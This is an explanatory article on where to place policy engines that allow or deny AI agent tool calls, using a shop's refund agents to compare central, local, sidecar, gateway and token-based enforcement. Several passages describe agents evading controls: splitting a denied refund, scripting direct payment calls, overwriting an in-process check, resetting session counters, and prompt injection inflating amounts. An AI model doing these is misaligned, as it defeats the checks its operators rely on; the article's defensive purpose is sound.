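# Central and local policy engines for AI agent actions: latency, asynchronous operation and consistency

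## What a policy engine does when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. These range from small actions, such as looking up an order, to moving money, changing a firewall or publishing code. A policy engine is software that takes a proposed action and its context and returns a decision to allow the action, deny it or ask a person.

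Policy engines predate AI agents and come from access control, the field of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. The hard choice is where to put them. One central engine can answer every request over a network, but then each action waits for a reply, and if the engine fails, it fails for every agent at once. Alternatively, each agent can have an engine close by that works from a copy of the rules, which a central authority updates. This is fast, but after a rule change, the engine keeps applying the old rules until the new copy arrives.

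### The refund desk

Suppose an online shop runs 200 AI agents that answer customers and may issue refunds. They reach the payment service through 20 gates, with ten agents to a gate. Each gate allows or blocks the actions that reach it. No single refund may exceed $500, and all the agents together may pay out no more than $10,000 a day. At noon the finance manager, worried about a run of false claims, cuts the limit per refund to $50 but leaves the daily cap unchanged.

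At the old limit, 20 refunds of the largest size, one for each gate, use up the day's cap. At the new limit, it takes 200, one for each agent.

For example, a customer asks for a refund on an $80 kettle that arrived cracked. The rules allow the refund at 11:59 but forbid it at 12:01.

### From the tool call to the payment

The model only produces text. The orchestrator, the program that runs the model, invokes tools according to that text. For the kettle, the text is a tool call that names the tool, process_refund, and gives an order number and the amount, 80. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the control between the model's text and the tools, arguing that security engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor.

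The orchestrator sends the call to the payment service, and the gate, which the access-control literature calls a policy enforcement point (PEP), intercepts it. The gate holds the call and converts it into a query for the policy engine. AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, represents each tool as an "action" in the rule language and passes the call's arguments as context. The gate also has to include the caller's identity, which it takes from the agent's credential.

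The question goes to the decision point (PDP in the literature), where the policy engine evaluates the rules. To answer it, the decision point needs the rules from a rule store, which receives the manager's change first. It also needs the permission data, which shows the agent's role, who placed the order and how old the order is. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls the corresponding functions the policy administration point and the policy information point.

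At 11:59 the decision point returns "allow", the gate forwards the call, and the payment service sends $80 to the customer. At 12:01, with the new limit in force, the decision point returns "deny". The call never reaches the payment service, and the agent gets a refusal that it can explain to the customer or pass to a staff member.

Only some engines can return the third answer, "ask a person". Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, can return any structured data, including a request for approval. Cedar, the rule language that AgentCore uses, returns only allow or deny, but a designer can make approval a condition of the rule. For example, AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if the session's history contains a matching approval from the past hour.

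How well a rule protects against misuse depends heavily on where its inputs come from. AWS points out that a customer's tier can come from a signed token that the model can't alter, whereas the model itself writes the arguments of the call. If a malicious message tricks the agent into asking for $400 on an $80 kettle, a rule that only compares the amount with $500 will let it through. The rule limits the loss, but to establish that $80 is the right figure, the decision point would have to fetch the price from the order system.

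The agent must also be unable to bypass the gate. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through it. They acknowledge that enforced compliance assumes the environment offers no way around the engine. An agent that can write and run code, for example, might call the payment service directly. The obvious precaution is to keep the payment credentials at the gate, where the agent can't reach them.

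AgentCore can also apply the rules before an agent calls a tool. When the agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would always deny. If the shop banned all refunds, the refund tool would be hidden. In the kettle example, the tool stays on the list because whether the rules allow the call depends on the amount.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

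The oldest common way to write the shop's rule is by role. In role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to roles and users to roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gave the standard formal version, in which both assignments are many-to-many: a user can have several roles and a role several users, and the same holds for roles and permissions. A user opens a session and activates some of their roles, and the session then has all the permissions of those roles. For the refund, the rule is that any agent in the role refund-agent may call process_refund. The shop writes this rule once and assigns 200 agents to the role.

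This leaves out the refund amount. An administrator can define a "refund up to $500" permission, but may then need separate variants for order age, region and customer tier, and the list of roles multiplies. NIST's guide calls the result "role explosion". Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being, though they noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". They also left control over sequences of operations out of their model, and for agents that omission matters more.

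Attribute-based access control evaluates properties of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings, such as the time of day. The refund rule now allows a refund if the agent's role is refund-agent, the amount is at most $500, and the customer placed the order within the last 90 days. The role is one attribute among several, which is why NIST's guide treats role-based control as a special case of attribute-based control. The manager's change at noon now requires changing only one number.

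Relationship-based control grants permission according to the links between things. For example, a rule might let an agent refund an order if the agent is handling a support case for the customer who placed it. This stops an agent in conversation with one customer from refunding another customer's purchase, an error that checks on role and amount would miss. The drawback is that the links change whenever a case opens or closes, so the permission data can be out of date within minutes even if the rules stay the same. A real shop would probably want to check role, amount and relationship together.

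### The rule as code

Policy-as-code means writing such rules in a formal language and then versioning and testing them like software. Here is the refund rule in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, with the role and the amount but without the order's age:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "process_refund"
    "refund-agent" in data.roles[input.agent]
    input.amount <= data.limits.per_refund
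}
```

The first line names the package "refunds", so that a gate can request the value of "allow" in it. The second line sets "allow" to false unless a rule makes it true. The rule begins at "allow if" and applies only when all three conditions between the braces hold.

In the conditions, "input" is the query from the gate and "data" is the permission data. The first condition restricts the rule to the refund tool. The second looks up this agent's roles and checks that refund-agent is among them. The third compares the amount with the current limit. If a value is missing, say because the model left out the amount, Rego treats the condition as undefined, the rule fails and the default of deny applies.

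If a second rule is also named "allow", a refund passes when either rule allows it, so adding one can let more refunds through but never fewer. The figure 500 is stored in the data rather than the rule, so the rule stays the same when the manager changes the figure at noon. A shop that has written 500 into the rule itself must send out a new rule. A team should know whether a change requires sending new data or a new rule to the 20 gates.

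Cedar expresses the same content as rules that each start with "permit" or "forbid". It denies a request that matches no rule, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of matching "permit" rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has its own refund rule, which is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Open Policy Agent's *Access Control Systems* has the opposite mismatch in a rule for share purchases, where the comment sets the limit at under $2 million but the code accepts exactly $2 million. Writing a rule in code does not remove its ambiguity, but it does fix one interpretation, and a test at the boundary will show which.

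Because Cedar has no loops or stored state, automated reasoning tools can compare two versions of a rule set and report whether the new one allows more. In AWS's example, a bulk discount has an exception for limited editions, and the rule's author adds a condition that limits the exception to quantities above 200. The exception then covers less, so the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked. People who change limits in a hurry make this kind of mistake because adding a condition looks like tightening the rule.

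Because of this restriction, Cedar returns the same decision for the same request regardless of what happened before, so it cannot express a daily cap on its own.

### What changes when the user is an agent

Access control was developed for people and for programs with fixed routines, but a model generates an agent's actions at run time. Kaptein and colleagues note that two runs of the same task can take different paths, and that they have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. Because the sequence of actions can vary between runs, nobody can approve it in advance.

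An agent may also work around a refusal. If a gate refuses an $80 refund under the new limit, the agent may issue two $40 refunds to complete the task, and a rule that checks each request separately will pass both. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent, the path it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a state shared across all agents. The output is the probability that the action breaks the policy, usually 0 or 1. They describe ordinary access control as using only the agent and the type of action. That description fits role-based control well but slightly understates attribute-based control, which can also use the amount. A policy engine still needs the path to catch the split refund and the shared state to enforce the daily cap.

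Agents also make calls quickly and in parallel. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about past events to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an example from the announcement in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, against a cap of $5,000, before any of them has settled. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and permits all three, for a total of $6,000. A second rule, which differs by one word, adds up requests instead. It has already counted $4,000 when the third transfer arrives, so it denies that transfer.

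Even the correct version would not protect the shop, because AgentCore keeps its history per session and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, and that sums do not carry across sessions. Two hundred agents in 200 sessions would have 200 separate totals, each of which could approach $10,000, so the cap needs a counter that all the agents share.

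Human approval scales badly at the speed at which AI agents act. AWS warns of approval fatigue, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to read a lot of context under time pressure ends up approving actions without properly checking them.

Rules can change during a long task. An agent that starts on a batch of complaints at 11:50 may not reach its last refund until 12:10, when the limit it started under no longer applies. When an administrator adds or updates a rule that depends on session history, AgentCore ends open sessions, and the next request in an old session fails with an error. The agent must then start a new session with an empty history. This avoids judging old events by new rules, but it also means that tightening a rule resets its running total to zero.

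An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent, which may be behind a different gate. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with an information barrier between its advisers and its traders. The advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and then delegates a question to the trading agent, whose reply may combine information from both sides. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, so an engine that checked only one of them would find nothing wrong. In the shop, a refund agent might pass the kettle refund to another agent whose gate has not yet received the new limit.

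### Remembered answers, and where the decision point can stand

Complete mediation, a computer security principle named in 1975, requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. The principle came with a warning that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result whenever authority changes.

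That half-century-old statement describes the consistency problem. A local copy of the refund rules, a cached "allow", a credential that lists an agent's role and an approval that a manager gave in the morning are all remembered results. When the manager changes the $500 limit at noon, the shop may have 20 remembered copies of it, all correct until that minute. Each copy is then a stale policy, meaning rules or permission data at a gate that the authority has since changed. The propagation delay is the time from the manager's change to its enforcement at a given gate.

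In the central arrangement, each of the 20 gates sends its refund requests to one shared policy engine. The manager changes the limit in one place, and the new limit applies to the next request through any gate, provided that no gate caches old answers. The engine can also keep the running total for the daily cap. But every refund has to wait for a trip across the network, and when the engine is unreachable, none of the 200 agents can get a decision.

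In the local arrangement, a decision point sits beside each gate or inside the agent's own runtime and works from a copy of the rules. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes such a check, which this toolkit for building agents runs when an agent invokes a tool. The rules can still be written centrally. According to Styra's *What is Open Policy Agent?*, hundreds or thousands of engines can pull their rules and data from one control plane. Local engines answer quickly, and a broken network link does not stop the work, but the manager's change has to reach all 20 copies of the rules. Kaptein and colleagues object that an agent able to write code could in principle bypass checks that run within its own process, which is a security reason to put the decision point beside the gate rather than inside the agent's runtime.

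In the mixed arrangement, the gate decides what it can from its own copy of the rules and sends the rest to the central engine. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes a version for network routers in which a local refusal is final and the central engine makes the final decision on everything else. After noon, a gate with the new limit could refuse the kettle refund by itself. A $40 refund would pass the local check and then go to the central engine, which holds the day's total. The time saved depends on how many of the shop's rules a gate can apply on its own.

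## Sorting rules by the information they need

A gate can apply a rule on its own if it has all the information the rule needs. The limit on a single refund needs only the amount, which arrives with the request, but the daily cap needs a total that no single gate has. A team can therefore settle much of the design by listing the information each rule needs.

### Rules that no gate can apply

Some rules should come off the list at the start. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives six criteria for whether a rule suits enforcement at run time:

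- The harm has to be prevented in advance, because a later review would come too late.
- Software can observe everything relevant before the action.
- The rule is crisp.
- Applying it takes little social or ethical judgement.
- Mistakes are hard to undo.
- A log can show clearly what the control did.

Koch applies the criteria to a hypothetical procurement agent. Requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 scores high. Requiring supplier rankings to stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low because it is too open-ended for a fixed check, so Koch leaves it to ranking design, audits and human review.

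At the refund desk, "be generous to customers we have let down" fails for the same reason. "Never refund an item that the customer has kept" is precise, but nobody knows at the time of the refund whether the customer will return the item. The shop could instead require a scanned return label, which a gate can check. Koch warns that such translations can turn a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic, and this one might, because the scan shows that the customer posted a parcel but not what was in it. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and has not tested them on a working system, so they are better used as questions for a design review than as a score.

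### A procedure for the rest

Each remaining rule can be sorted by listing every value it reads and who can change each one. A value may arrive with the request, an administrator or another system may change it occasionally, earlier steps of the same task may have set it, or any agent may change it at any moment. A rule that reads several kinds of value belongs in the category of the most demanding one. A rule that combines two conditions, such as a limit per refund and a daily cap, is best split in two, so that a gate can refuse a refund over the limit without checking the daily total.

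| Information needed | Refund rule | Can a local engine decide it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The request | No refund may exceed $50 | Yes, once it has the current limit |
| Slowly changing shared data | The agent must have the role refund-agent | Yes, but only as of its last update |
| The history of the task | Refunds in one support case may not exceed $50 in total | Yes, if every request in the case passes through the same gate |
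| Totals across all agents | Refunds may not exceed $10,000 a day | No, unless the gate has its own share of the cap |

The list of values is incomplete if two situations match on every listed value but need different answers. For example, a $40 refund is allowed when the day's total is $2,000 but forbidden when it is $9,990. If the gate's inputs are the same in both cases, the list is missing the day's total. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that an engine can judge every request correctly only if no such pair exists, and that extra reasoning by a model cannot make up for the missing value.

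The test has to be repeated when the rules change. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times each. Engines that kept the original rules and inputs accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. Engines with updated rules but the original inputs accepted no invalid purchases, but they blocked 2,618 valid ones because they could not tell them from invalid ones. Cutting the refund limit from $500 to $50 doesn't affect the sorting because the rule still uses the same values, but adding a monthly limit per customer would.

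### Requests and shared data

A rule that depends only on the request is the easiest to apply locally. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls such rules stateless. Its example is a cap of 10 credits on each transfer, which an engine can apply without looking up earlier transfers.

Rules about the agent alone take even less work to check. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an engine can check once, when a task starts, that an agent has a registered owner and purpose. They also put permitted working hours in this group, but that is less convincing because a task that starts at 16:55 may run past a 17:00 limit.

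Roles, order dates and lists of blocked customers are shared data that change slowly, and a local engine's copy of them may be out of date. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) notes that when servers are out of contact, a system cannot guarantee both an answer and the latest value. The team therefore has to decide how old a copy it will accept for each value. An order date never changes, so a copy from last week will do. If the shop has just found that someone is misusing an agent, the copy of that agent's role may need to be no more than a few seconds old.

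### The history of a task

The history rule in the table adds up the refunds in one support case, so it catches an agent that splits the $80 kettle refund into two of $40.

The engine can apply such a rule without keeping or rereading the whole history. Kaptein and colleagues propose a state vector, a short list of values that the engine updates after each step. Their examples are the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. They call the vector a "sufficient statistic", the statistical term for a summary that keeps everything relevant to a particular question. For the kettle, the vector holds the total refunded in the case, which starts at $0 and rises to $40 after the first refund. The second request would bring the total to $80, so the engine denies that request.

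The vector must hold the amount left. A flag for "some allowance left" would be the same at $40 as at $5, although a $20 refund is valid only at $40. Heng's exact rule is that two histories can share one stored state if every possible continuation is either valid after both or invalid after both. Tracking a budget of *B* units and *k* duties that the agent must complete before it finishes requires (*B* + 1) × 2^*k* + 2 states. Suppose the shop counts in whole dollars, and the agent must confirm the customer's identity and record a reason before it closes the case. With *B* = 50 and *k* = 2, there are 206 states, and the engine can store the state in nine bits, however long the conversation was.

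A case can exceed its refund limit when its requests go through different gates. If a load balancer sends the first $40 refund to gate 3 and the second to gate 7, both pass because each gate's vector starts at $0. The shop can prevent this by sending every request in a case to the same gate. This adds little overhead while the gates are working, since different cases don't need to coordinate. But if gate 3 fails, the vector is lost unless the gate has saved it elsewhere, and a replacement that starts from $0 lets the agent use the full limit again.

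The vector could also travel with the task in a signed token. This works if the agent makes one call at a time, but two parallel calls can present the same token, both showing $0. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach. It keeps one authoritative history of everything the system has admitted and evaluates each new action against all of it, so an agent's earlier actions still count when it switches to another interface. But the gates have to reach that history, so the check is no longer local.

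Delegation also splits the history of actions between agents. Kaptein and colleagues consider it unsolved what a sub-agent should report to the agent that called it, but they would have it return at least the highest sensitivity level and any information-barrier tags. These are easy to combine because the engine keeps the higher level and every tag. A spending total is harder because the customer already has the $80 by the time two $40 refunds are added together. The calling agent would have to give the sub-agent part of its own $50 limit before delegating.

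### Totals across all agents

The daily cap raises the same problem for the whole shop. Bailis and colleagues worked out when separate servers can accept changes without consulting each other and still preserve an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the day's refunds total at most $10,000". Several servers start from the same valid state, each accepts changes that keep its own copy valid, and then they merge their copies. If the merged state is always valid, the operations are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues prove that servers can keep the invariant, answer every request and eventually agree without coordinating if and only if the operations have this property.

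The limit per refund passes the test because if every refund in two lists is at most $50, so is every refund in the combined list. The daily cap fails because gates can approve refunds that are valid separately but exceed the cap together. Suppose the total is $9,960 and gates 3 and 7 each approve a $40 refund. Each gate's copy then shows exactly $10,000, which is within the cap, but the merged total is $10,040. Cancelling refunds would be safe because it only lowers the total. Any design that adds refunds under a cap must coordinate at some point, though the designer can choose when.

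The most direct way is a central counter that every refund must pass. Bailis and colleagues calculated that coordinating each commit between Virginia and Oregon took 83 milliseconds, which allows about 12 commits a second on the same item. That is enough capacity for this shop, because even at a peak of $100 in refunds a second, it would stay within that rate unless its average refund fell to about $8.

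Showing agents the running total does not replace a counter that can block commands. Heng gave a team of three agents a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded it in all five runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When the software blocked the twenty-first command, or gave each role a fixed quota, the team never went over. The experiment had only five runs per arrangement, with one model on one task, but the gap is wide. Even with the count visible, the median was 29 commands.

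The counter must also reserve the money before the action starts. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) had three agents check a shared budget, wait for a model call to finish and only then record its cost. All three passed the check, like the parallel transfers in AWS's example, and together they overspent in 30 of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation before the call, they overspent in none. Khan set the model to give nearly identical output each time, so the trials show how the error happens but don't measure how often it would. Khan's catalogue of budget problems, collected from public bug reports, has 11 entries with the same pattern, so the error also happens in practice.

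### Thirty seconds between updates

Suppose the shop wants to avoid a central check on every refund. Each gate adds up its own refunds and exchanges totals with the others every 30 seconds. In a burst of false claims, each gate may approve up to $5 a second, or $150 between updates, so 20 gates may approve up to $3,000 in total.

The overshoot is largest when an update shows $9,850. Each gate then has room for $150 by its own count and uses all of it before the next update, which brings the day's total to $12,850, an overshoot of $2,850. If the gates didn't add their own refunds to the last shared total, the overshoot could reach almost $3,000. The overshoot could nearly double if each gate fetched the shared total just before the others reported theirs, because the figures would then be up to a minute old.

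The overshoot is proportional to the number of gates, the spending rate and the interval between updates. Updating every second would reduce it to about $100. The gates could instead stop when the shared total reaches $7,150, which allows for the worst case but may leave up to $2,850 unused on a busy day. Both remedies assume that the updates arrive. If the gates lose contact at the start of the day and keep paying, each can pay out $10,000 before its own count reaches the limit, for a total of $200,000. A gate that misses an update should stop paying, or at least stop after a small fixed amount.

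### Fixed shares and escrow

The shop can give each gate a fixed share of $500. As long as no gate exceeds its share, the total cannot exceed $10,000, and the gates don't need to communicate during the day. But if ten busy gates use up their shares and ten quiet ones pay out $100 each, the busy gates turn customers away while $4,000 goes unused.

Smaller shares make this worse. If the shop had divided the cap among its 200 agents, each would have had $50, and no agent could have paid the $80 kettle refund at 11:59, even though the rules allowed it then. Khan produced an extreme case by splitting a budget of 60 units into three shares of 20 when each call had to reserve 31. No agent could make a call, although the undivided budget would have covered one.

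Escrow keeps the safety of shares but lets gates transfer unused allowance. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) builds it into a data structure called a bounded counter. In the paper's example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract one, and three replicas (copies of the counter) can hold 10 rights each. A replica can use its own rights without contacting the others and can transfer spare ones to another replica. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures that separate servers can update and later merge, notes that the ordinary kinds cannot enforce such a global limit. Escrow adds that ability by dividing the rights beforehand.

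In the shop, a gate's allowance is its original share, plus what it has received, minus what it has given away and spent. If gate 3 has spent $180 and transfers $200 to gate 7, it has $120 left. Only gate 3 records its spending and outgoing transfers, so its calculated allowance always includes every deduction. That allowance can be too low if a transfer from another gate hasn't arrived yet, but it can never be too high. A delayed message may leave $200 unused for a while, but two gates can never both spend it.

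A gate that has used up its allowance and lost contact must still refuse requests. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that no protocol can avoid this. Suppose two gates are out of contact and one unit of budget is left that neither owns. If each gate must approve a request when only it receives one, both will approve and overspend the budget when both receive one, because neither can tell the two situations apart.

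Zhu and Wang also describe an error that can occur even when the shares are correct. A gate reserves $50, sends the refund to the payment service and gets no reply. After a time-out, it returns the $50 to its allowance and uses it to pay another customer, but then the first payment goes through too. A longer time-out doesn't help, since the gate cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost reply. The gate has to keep the $50 reserved until the payment service confirms either that it made the payment or that it never will.

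Allowances also make it slower to reduce the cap. If the manager halved it at noon, the shop would have to recover allowance from the gates, and a gate out of contact could keep spending. To limit this, the centre could hold most of the $10,000 and top each gate up to $100 whenever its allowance fell below $50. The gates would then never have more than $2,000 in total, but they would need to contact the centre more often.

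### Single-use approvals and separation of duty

At 12:01 the manager may approve the $80 kettle refund as a single-use exception, which is in effect a budget of one. If gates 3 and 7 both receive a copy of the approval and both accept it, the customer gets $160. Bailis and colleagues note that separate servers can safely pick some unused number but cannot safely claim a particular one. Gate 7 can therefore number new approvals without contacting the other gates or a central server, by starting each number with 7, as in 7-0031. But the gates cannot determine separately that approval 7-0031 is still unused.

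The shop can treat the approval like a share of the cap and make it valid at one named gate. That gate can check the approval without consulting another system, but if the gate fails, the customer has to wait. Alternatively, the shop can keep a shared record and mark the approval as used in the same write that releases the payment. The same two options apply to a credential that can be used more than once, up to a fixed limit.

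Separation of duty means that one party may not carry out two conflicting steps, such as assessing a claim and paying it. If the payment request includes a signed record of who assessed the claim, the gate can decide from the request alone by comparing two names. It is harder to enforce a broader rule, such as that an agent that has assessed any claim from a customer may not pay that customer on the same day. Agent 12 could assess one of a customer's claims through gate 3 while paying another through gate 7. Each gate's record would look valid, and the violation would appear only when the gates merged their records.

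Fixed roles solve this the way fixed shares solve the cap. If agents 1 to 100 only assess and agents 101 to 200 only pay, every gate can apply the rule from the agent's role, but some agents will sit idle while work piles up for others. Information barriers have the same structure, and delayed updates carry the same risk. Kaptein and colleagues describe an engine whose shared records agree only after a delay, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

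Routing can turn some of these shared rules into history rules. If every request about a customer goes through the same gate, that gate has the customer's full record and can apply the broader rule by itself. But each request passes through only one gate, so if the shop also has a rule that counts per agent, routing by customer leaves each agent's records spread across 20 gates. Routing doesn't help with the daily cap, because the cap covers every refund in the shop.

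## Choosing where the decision is made

Even when a gate can apply a rule on its own, the team must still choose where the rule runs. The team can put the decision point in a remote service, in a gateway that many agents share, in a separate process beside each agent, or in a library inside the agent's own program. It can also make the decision in advance and write it into a signed token. These options differ in who can bypass the check, what information the check receives, and how many copies need updating when a limit changes.

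Writing the rule into the model's instructions does not replace any of these options. Microsoft tested agents protected only by safety instructions in the prompt, and more than one in four of the 45 attacks succeeded.

### A central service or a shared gateway

An agent can't access the memory or rules of a remote central service, so to change a decision it would need administrator rights or control of the connection. An attacker posing as the service could answer "allow" to every query. Yavatkar and colleagues therefore required the gate and the decision point to verify each other's identity before communicating.

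The service suits the daily cap and single-use approvals, and the manager only has to change one copy of the limit, or a few if the service runs on several servers. But it has only the information the gates send it, and it can't stop a payment that doesn't pass through a gate.

A shared gateway sits between the agents and their tools, and the decision point is inside the gateway or attached to it. This is how AgentCore's policy feature works, which AWS released for general use in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes the controls as centralised and outside the agent's code. An administrator creates a policy engine, stores rules in it and attaches it to a gateway. The shop's developers can rewrite an agent or change its model without touching the refund rule, which the agent cannot access.

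AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design that deterministically enforces policy on every agent action that goes through the gateway. It does not cover other actions. For example, an agent that can run commands on its own machine can delete a local file without making any call that the gateway could block. The gateway also receives only the agent's tool calls, not its plan.

Administrators can also switch off enforcement by mistake. AWS says that an AgentCore engine in log-only mode records whether it would have allowed or denied each call but doesn't enforce the decision. Individual rules have the same setting. If someone tests the $50 limit as a log-only rule and forgets to activate it, the log will show a denial for the kettle, but the customer will still get $80.

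If each of the shop's 20 gateways contains its own engine, the new limit has to reach 20 copies of the rules. An AgentCore gateway's configuration refers to its engine by an identifier, so several gateways could share one engine, and the manager would then edit one set of rules.

### Beside the agent or inside it

A sidecar is a separate process that runs next to a program and provides it with a service. In Kubernetes, a common system for running software in containers, the agent and the sidecar can be two containers in one unit that communicate over the machine's internal network connection. The policy engine can also be a library that the agent's program loads into its own process and calls like any other function.

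The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released as open source in April, supports both. Its policy engine keeps no state between requests. Each request carries its own context, so the same engine can run behind a load balancer, in a sidecar or in a serverless function (mosiddi, 2026). The engine can't keep the day's total, so the shop would still need a shared counter.

According to Microsoft's *Integration Tiers*, the software that runs the agent must call the toolkit's sidecar before each tool call, because the sidecar doesn't intercept tool calls itself. An agent that bypasses that software also bypasses the policy check. Microsoft plans an integration that would intercept the traffic automatically but has not shipped it. Until it does, installing the sidecar without adding these calls leaves the agent's tool calls unchecked.

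*Integration Tiers* also rates how well the toolkit covers 11 security risks for agents listed by OWASP, a software security foundation. The sidecar fully covers none of them. The library, called at the main steps of the agent's loop, covers six, and deeper integration with the agent's framework covers eight. These are Microsoft's own ratings of features, and they don't measure how often attacks succeed. The pattern is plausible, because a check inside the program can use information, such as the contents of the agent's memory, that never reaches a sidecar or gateway.

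Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists seven points at which an engine could step in:

- when the agent forms a plan
- when it retrieves information
- when it picks a tool
- when it fills in the arguments
- when the call leaves the system
- when the result comes back
- when the system writes the audit record.

If an agent plans to split the kettle refund, a check on the plan could stop it before it makes the first $40 payment. All agent frameworks expose the tool call, but few expose the plan as a separate step, so a library can check the plan only in those few.

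Moving the policy check inside the agent's process weakens the boundary between them. Microsoft's *Architecture* places the toolkit's enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that executes the agent's code. If the agent can run its own Python code there, it can replace the function that checks refunds with one that always returns "allow". For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container, with the policy check inside it. The container protects the host and the other agents, but the agent still shares a process with the check.

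A library also depends on each developer to set it up correctly. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed", although an error during evaluation blocks the action. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that rules that refer to a tool by name can fail to apply if the tool is registered under an unexpected name. For example, if a developer registers the refund tool as issue_credit, a rule that forbids process_refund above $50 no longer applies. The toolkit's strict mode prevents both problems by denying any action that no rule allows, as Cedar always does. The shop would have to verify that setting in each of its 200 copies.

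Microsoft also decided to keep language models out of the final decision. *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026) argues that decisions must be reproducible and must not depend on whether a model is available. This affects placement because a sidecar that had to query a hosted model would again be waiting for a remote service. The drawback is that the engine can't interpret free text, such as a customer's account of how the kettle broke.

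### Who holds the credentials

A policy check reliably blocks a payment only if the agent can't pay without passing it. Suppose the check runs inside agent 12's own process and refuses the $80 refund, so the agent writes a short script that sends the payment request directly. The customer gets the $80 if the agent's code can read the payment service's key, but the payment service rejects the request if only gate 3 has the key.

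A gate inside a process that the agent controls therefore protects less than one that holds the credentials. It still catches mistakes, which may be most of the violations in an ordinary week. But it can't contain an agent that can run code once a malicious message has turned that agent against the shop.

Giving the agent a short-lived credential is a compromise. agentgateway (2026), a project that builds a gateway for agents, prefers to have the gateway add the credential to each outgoing request. It argues that the agent then never has anything worth stealing, whereas a temporary credential is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory. The project has an interest in recommending gateways, but a five-minute credential does leave time for many $500 refunds if the payment service itself enforces no limit.

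AWS supports the stronger arrangement, in which the gateway itself logs in to the target service, using credential providers that an administrator sets up. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says only that agents never get direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens (which a program exchanges for new short-term credentials). That wording would allow an agent to hold a short-term credential, so a team should check which arrangement it has built.

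Microsoft's toolkit leaves tracking and revoking an agent's credentials to other software, according to *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. In the document's example, an agent receives email access for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't need it. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task also gets the email access.

The rules are at least as important after the credential moves to the gate, because an agent that can't steal the payment key can still ask the gate to use it for any refund the rules allow, and the gate will do so. The gate also becomes a more valuable target, since an attacker who breaks into gate 3 gets a key that ten agents previously held.

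### A decision carried in a signed token

The shop can also make part of the decision before the agent needs it. A central service checks agent 12's role at 11:55 and issues a signed token that lets the agent make refunds of up to $500 until 12:10. When the agent presents the token, the gate verifies the signature, the time and the amount without needing to contact the central service or keep a copy of the role list.

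Tallam traces this approach to macaroons, a kind of token. The holder of a macaroon can add conditions to it, but nobody can remove them. Agent 12 could add the conditions "up to $40" and "only this order" to its token before passing it to a helper. The helper could restrict the token further but couldn't restore the $500 limit.

Tallam applies the same principle to chains of delegation. An agent's effective authority is the set of unexpired permissions that every member of the chain holds. If the shop allows agent 12 to issue refunds, search orders and use email, and agent 12 passes only the order search permission to a helper, the helper can only search orders. The software calculated the right set for all 5,000 random chains tested, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission the delegating agent lacked. Tallam simulated the agents and the surrounding infrastructure, so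 the test confirms the calculation but not the security of a working deployment.

An agent can't alter a token without the signing key. But if holding a token is enough to use it, anyone who copies it can use it. A token is also limited to what the issuer knew and what the gate can check in the request, so the gate can't use it to confirm that the day's total is still below $10,000.

Changing the central limit at noon doesn't change the tokens already in circulation, so Agent 12's token still allows $500 until 12:10. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the gate first compares the action's expected version with the current one, and only then checks what the token permits. If the versions differ, the action needs a new decision even though the token hasn't expired. To use this check, the shop would write the policy version into each token. A gate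 that has received the noon change can then reject every token issued before it, but a gate that has missed the change will still accept them.

### A local answer and a central one

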